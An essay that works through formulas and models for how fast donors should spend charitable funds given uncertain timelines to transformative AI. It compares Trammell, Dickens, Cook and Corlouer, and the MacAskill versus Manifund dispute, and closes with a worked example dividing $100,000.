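A donor with η = 1 who sees only a 1% yearly risk to her money should spend 1% of it a year. If she adds a 10% yearly chance that money becomes useless, or even odds within about seven years, her rate rises to 11% and the fund shrinks by 8% a year. A higher η means she dislikes uneven spending more, so with η at 2 she spends 7% a year. With η at 0.5, she doesn't mind spending most of the money early, and the rate rises to 19%.

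At r = 30%, a reserve grows about sixfold in seven years, yet the donor with η = 1 still spends 11%, the same as at r = 3%. The higher return makes saving more attractive, but it also means she will have more money later, so an extra dollar will do less good then. These two effects cancel at η = 1, but the second is stronger at η = 2, so a donor with that value spends 20.5% now.

At η = 0.5 the formula gives a spending rate of −8%, which is impossible. Trammell shows that no best plan exists whenever the result is zero or less, because starting to spend in a later year always does more good. This isn't a reason to wait forever, since returns of 30% can't last and a cause can absorb only so much money. But it does mean that the prospect of very high AI returns favours saving only if η is below 1.

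Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studied a more general problem in which prices, returns and the discount rate can all change over time. He concluded that on standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances, whether they want to help people soon or improve the distant future. That fits the 1% in the first column of the table. The second column applies to a donor who accepts his reasoning but expects transformative AI within a decade and thinks money will be useless afterwards.

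### When the transition is the best time to spend

The 11% figure assumes that money stops being useful at the AI transition. MacAskill and Davidson expect the transition to be the best time to spend most of the money. If they are right, the rule fails, because δ counts the arrival of AI only as a loss.

At η = 1 the rule is easy to repair. Let h be the yearly chance that the transition begins, and let δ cover only the other risks. Let Y express how much the transition matters, in years of ordinary giving. If Y is 10, having 1% more money at the transition does as much good as spending 1% more in each of ten ordinary years. Y should already allow for the chance that the money is unusable by then. Solving the same problem with this extra term gives

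$$\text{share of the fund spent each year} = \frac{\delta + h}{1 + hY}$$

With δ at 1% and h at 10%, a donor who expects money to be useless at the transition has Y = 0 and spends 11% a year, as before. If the transition is worth ten ordinary years (Y = 10), she spends 5.5%, and if it is worth 63 (Y = 63), she spends 1.5%. Her investment return doesn't appear in the formula because η is still 1.

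Y should differ between causes. It may be close to zero for malaria nets, since in many outcomes after the transition there is little need for nets or no way to buy them. It could be large for s-risk research that AI will do cheaply, or for bargains about the treatment of digital minds. A donor who supports both malaria nets and s-risk work therefore needs a separate spending rate for each.

### Averaging over possible dates

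Both formulas assume that the transition, if it hasn't begun yet, is equally likely to begin in any year, which hardly anyone believes. Dickens, who put much of his earnings from a technology startup into a donor-advised fund, published a model in May 2026 that works with any timeline. He assumes that his money won't matter after the singularity (roughly, the AI transition). If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can have compounding effects, later gifts benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more.

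Since he doesn't know the date, he works out the equal yearly amount for each possible one and then averages them by probability. If w(T) is the probability that the transition comes in year T, then

$$\text{share of the starting budget given in year } n = \sum_{T \ge n} \frac{w(T)}{T}$$

Suppose the AI era is equally likely to begin after five years or after ten. The donor spends half the budget over five years, at 10% of the total a year, and the other half over ten years, at 5% a year. Total spending is therefore 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the last five. If the AI era begins after five years, a quarter of the budget is still unspent.

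Dickens tried two distributions with a median timeline of seven years. Under the log-normal distribution, the transition is as likely to take more than 14 years as less than 3.5. The Pareto distribution allows for much longer waits, and he set it to rule out a transition in the first three years. Both imply spending about 20% of the starting budget in the first year and less each year after that, with spending falling faster under the Pareto distribution.

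A donor certain of having seven years would give 14% a year. Uncertainty raises the first gift because an early date increases the yearly amount more than a late date reduces it. For example, giving over five years means 20% a year and giving over ten years means 10%. Those rates average 15%, but giving over the average period of 7.5 years means only 13.3%.

A donor with η = 1 who wanted to do the most expected good would spend in proportion to the chance that money still works in each year, rather than use Dickens's average. In the example, five certain years and five more at even odds add up to 7.5 expected years, so she would give 13.3% a year for the first five years and 6.7% a year for the next five. In general, her first year's share is 1 divided by the expected number of years left. If a log-normal distribution with a median of seven years is wide enough to produce Dickens's 20%, its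 average is nearly ten years, and she would start at about 10%. Most of the gap between 10% and 20% comes from averaging the yearly rates rather than the years.

The choice hardly matters in the simple example, where following Dickens's schedule is about as bad for this donor as losing 2% of her budget. It matters more with a wide distribution of timelines. I would treat 20% a year as the upper end for someone with a seven-year median, unless she has an η well below 1 or specific reasons to hurry.

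Dickens left investment returns out of the model. He told a reader that the 5% he usually assumes is too small to change the results much. For a donor with η = 1, returns would only make the later gifts grow with the fund. He also suggests recalculating before each gift, because every year without a transition changes the odds. In his example, a donor who reaches the sixth year knows that five years remain and should give a fifth of what she has left, which is the same amount as in the original plan.

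### Earlier models

He had built a different model some years before, when surveys of forecasts put even odds on AGI by about 2050. It covers all donors to AI safety, who decide once a decade how much to spend on research without knowing how much it will take to make AGI safe. If they fund too little, everyone dies, and if they fund enough, they can use whatever money they have left afterward.

With a median timeline of 2050, spending peaked at about 3% of the fund a year in the decades around that date. With a median a century away, donors spent nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, they spent only 5% a year in the first decade, the highest rate under any timeline, and 1–2% a year afterwards.

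These rates are low mainly because money keeps its value after AGI in this model. In an earlier draft, money had no value after AGI, and spending was much faster, in some cases the whole fund at once. Donors in the model can also turn money into finished research instantly, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) estimated that the AI risk community was then spending at most 3% of its capital a year, and concluded that it should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

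In the model, a single funder buys research, which includes safety knowledge and skilled people, and influence over AI developers. The stock of research shrinks by about 3% a year, while influence halves in under three years. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. Doubling yearly spending produces only about 23% more research (η of roughly 0.7) or 15% more influence (η of roughly 0.8). Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, and this rate falls to 8.5% over a decade. The funder discounts the future by 2% a year for risks other than AGI.

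Together, research and influence determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success follows an S-curve, so the first steps of preparation achieve little, the middle ones a lot and the last ones little again. A computer then searches for the schedule with the best overall chance of success across the AGI timeline. These are the average yearly rates it found for 2022 to 2030:

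| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Because of the S-curve, difficulty has opposite effects on the spending rate at the two ends of the table. If the problem is hard and AGI is due in 2030, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all. If AGI is due in 2050, spending early on a hard problem barely raises the odds of success, and it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part.

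Cook began the project with s-risk funding in mind, because one large funder dominated that field, but the published results concern AGI going well in general. A single optimal schedule isn't enough for a donor who controls only part of the money, because that donor's best choice also depends on what other funders do. Cook and Corlouer also left out research that others pay for, which they expected to be the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, but for some no more than that.

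Cook's estimate of $32.3 billion in effective altruist wealth soon proved far too high, because more than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the model appeared. The assumed 20% growth came from the same total, and without his fortune the money would have grown by only about 6% a year since 2015. Cook and Corlouer found that slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though that rate stays above the 3% that donors were spending, and that a smaller fund should save longer.

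The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a period of months when funders know that AGI is coming and can spend quickly. When funders could spend 20% of their money in the final year, the result was 56% better than with no alarm. The best rate of spending before the alarm also rose, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. I wouldn't put much weight on these results. A reader found that the value of last-minute spending in the model depended on whether money was counted in dollars or millions of dollars, which shouldn't matter. The rates in the table assume no alarm, so they don't have this problem.

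Even under the model's own assumptions, the gains from better timing aren't huge. In most cases the best schedule did 5 to 15% better than spending each year what the fund had earned. Compared with spending a fixed 4% a year, it did 39% better for a medium problem with a 2030 median, but less than 2% better for a hard problem with a 2050 median.

When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040. The median is now late 2030, four years away, while even their shortest timeline left eight years until AGI. Their figures for a 2030 median are therefore no longer an extreme case.

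### MacAskill's 5% and Manifund's 30–50%

The 2026 dispute is about large donors with short timelines. In its 7 August reply to MacAskill, Manifund explains why it prefers to give early, but not how it arrived at 30–50% by the end of 2029 instead of the 5% in his draft.

MacAskill had not published the draft by late November, and Forethought's list of his articles, *William MacAskill*, includes none on when to donate. In October he discussed the subject again on a podcast with his colleague Mia Taylor. According to Forethought's summary, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), they explain why money spent on AI labour during the intelligence explosion could be valuable and why wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others. The summary mentions no percentage, so the 5% is public only through MacAskill's critics.

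Spread over the 3.4 years from August 2026 to the end of 2029, 5% of the budget is about 1.5% a year. Manifund's range is 10–18% of the remaining fund a year, ignoring returns.

The top of that range fits a donor who expects money to be useless after the transition and sees a 50% chance that the transition begins within about four years, which is roughly the Metaculus median. The bottom fits a donor who sees a 50% chance that it begins within seven years and expects it to be worth about one ordinary year of giving.

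The same seven-year odds give a yearly spending rate of 1.5% if a donor has an η of about two thirds and expects returns of 30% a year, or keeps η at 1 and believes the transition is worth 63 ordinary years. MacAskill seems to accept something like both, given the returns he expects from AI and the bargains he expects during the intelligence explosion.

His estimate also depends on the size of the budget. For a donor with $10 billion, 5% is $500 million, or about $150 million a year, which is roughly what he thinks today's opportunities can absorb. The estimate doesn't apply to a donor with $100,000.

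A large donor who can't decide between the two views can compare the losses from acting on each one if it is wrong. The table assumes η = 1, a 10% yearly chance that the transition begins and a 1% yearly chance that the donor loses the money for other reasons. It expresses the loss from a steady spending rate as the share of the starting budget whose loss would be equally bad.

| Share of the fund spent each year | Money is useless at the transition | Transition is worth 63 ordinary years |
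|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 68% | 0% |
| 5% | 22% | 14% |
| 11% | 0% | 45% |

Saving too much is the worst mistake in the table, but spending 5% a year loses less than a quarter of the budget in either case. A donor who wants to maximise the average result should weight each case by its probability and by how much is at stake, which is far more when the transition matters a great deal. Her best rate is about 2.6% if she gives that case even odds, and 6.7% if she gives it a 10% chance. So a large donor should spend 10% a year or more only if she is quite sure that money won't do much during the transition, or if she expects the transition very soon.

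### Putting numbers into the break-even condition

A spending rate suits a fund large enough to change how much a field receives. A small donor can simply ask whether her next dollar does more good now or later, and saving it is better when p × R × L is above 1. This table shows how large L has to be for a dollar she saves for seven years:

| Growth over seven years | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
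|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times (safe bonds) | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.41 times (5% a year) | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If savings earn 5% a year and there are even odds that the money will still be usable in seven years, a dollar spent then has to do about 1.4 times as much good as a dollar spent today. If the donor is saving for malaria nets, the price of nets would have to fall by about 30%, and it has been more likely to rise. If she is saving to pay researchers, their work would have to be about 40% more useful than it is now.

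With a tenfold return, L only has to exceed 0.2 for saving to be better, so a donor who expects a later dollar to do a quarter as much good as a dollar today would still be right to save it. MacAskill and Davidson's case therefore depends heavily on returns.

But a chance of a huge return is worth much less than the return itself. The AI shares in the earlier example have a 20% chance of growing thirtyfold and grow 6.6 times on average, so L has to exceed only 0.3 when p is 0.5. Once she allows for risk, L has to exceed 1.4 again at η = 1, and 2.3 at η = 2.

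Uncertainty about the date matters less than this. Suppose the transition is equally likely to come in 4, 12 or 24 years, savings earn 5%, and p starts at 0.5 and falls by 2% a year. L must exceed 1.8 if the transition comes in 4 years, 1.4 if it comes in 12 and 1.0 if it comes in 24. Averaging p × R over the three dates gives a required L of 1.33, close to the 1.4 for the middle date. The average would move much further if L also changed with the date, for example because a sudden early transition left no time to spend the money.

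### Dividing $100,000

The following division is an illustration, and several of its inputs are invented. The donor cares equally about present suffering and s-risks, so she assigns $50,000 to each. The equal split reflects her values, not a view about when to spend. She divides the money for present suffering between malaria nets and farmed animals. Of the s-risk money, $25,000 is for work that depends on people, such as training researchers and building trust with AI companies, and $25,000 is for research that AI may later do cheaply.

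Her short timeline has even odds of a transition within four years, in line with the Metaculus median for the first general AI system. Her medium timeline has even odds within 12 years, which is Toby Ord's median. Her long timeline has even odds within 24 years, matching the median expert forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, assuming AGI arrives at all. If the yearly chance of a transition is constant, it is 17.3% on the short timeline, 5.8% on the medium and 2.9% on the long.

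For relief, waiting another year pays only if the money's buying power grows faster than its expected value shrinks. Her savings earn 5% a year. The price of relief for poor people rises by 2.6%, which leaves growth of 2.4% for nets, while the cost of helping animals stays the same. She reckons that a dollar spent after the transition will do 0.35 times as much good as today for poor people and 0.42 times for animals, the averages from the earlier table of outcomes. She also allows 2% a year for losing the money or her resolve. If f is the value of a dollar after the transition, her savings have to grow each year by more than

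$$h(1-f) + 2\%$$

| | Short timeline | Middling timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth needed to wait with nets (she gets 2.4%) | 13.3% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Growth needed to wait with animals (she gets 5%) | 12.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

She should buy nets now in every case. She should help animals now if her timeline is short or medium, and save that money if it is long.

For s-risk work, she can compare L with the values required for saving in the three-date example, which are 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0. Work that depends on people will probably do less good per dollar later, because some opportunities will close and new donors may arrive. She therefore funds it now even with a long timeline, though only by a small margin in that case. For research that AI can do, suppose a dollar goes 50 times as far by the transition and there is a 10% chance that the question is still open. L is then 50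 × 0.1 = 5, so she saves that money in all three cases.

| Use | Short timeline | Middling timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief now | $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| S-risk work now | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Saving for later relief | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Saving for s-risk work at the transition | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

If the transition were 24 years away instead of 4, she would use only a quarter of her money differently. Her timeline matters less here than a large foundation's does, because her gifts are too small for her to need to choose a spending rate.

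Other inputs change the result more easily. With a medium timeline, the result for the animal money switches from spending to saving if she thinks a dollar after the transition will do 0.48 times as much good as a dollar today, instead of 0.42. With a short timeline, that figure has to exceed 0.83. A donor who is confident that factory farming will continue and that her savings will survive could therefore save for animals even if she expected the transition by 2030.

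Whether she saves the $25,000 for AI research depends on L, the product of two guesses. If a dollar goes 15 times as far rather than 50, L falls from 5 to 1.5. She would then spend the money now if the timeline is short, but still save it, by a narrow margin, if the timeline is middling. If a dollar goes less than ten times as far, she should spend it now whatever the timeline.

A confident forecast of tenfold growth would reverse nearly everything in the table, including the decision to buy nets now. Saving would then be worthwhile even if a dollar did only 0.35 times as much good after the transition. But 0.35 is an average over all outcomes, and a dollar spent on nets could do far less good in an AI boom. The donor would have to estimate the value of nets in that case before using the tenfold return to justify saving for them.

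She can check the assumption about cheap AI research more easily than any of the others. Each year, before renewing the reserve, she could ask an s-risk charity how much of its research AI did in the past twelve months, what that work cost, and how much time staff spent checking it.
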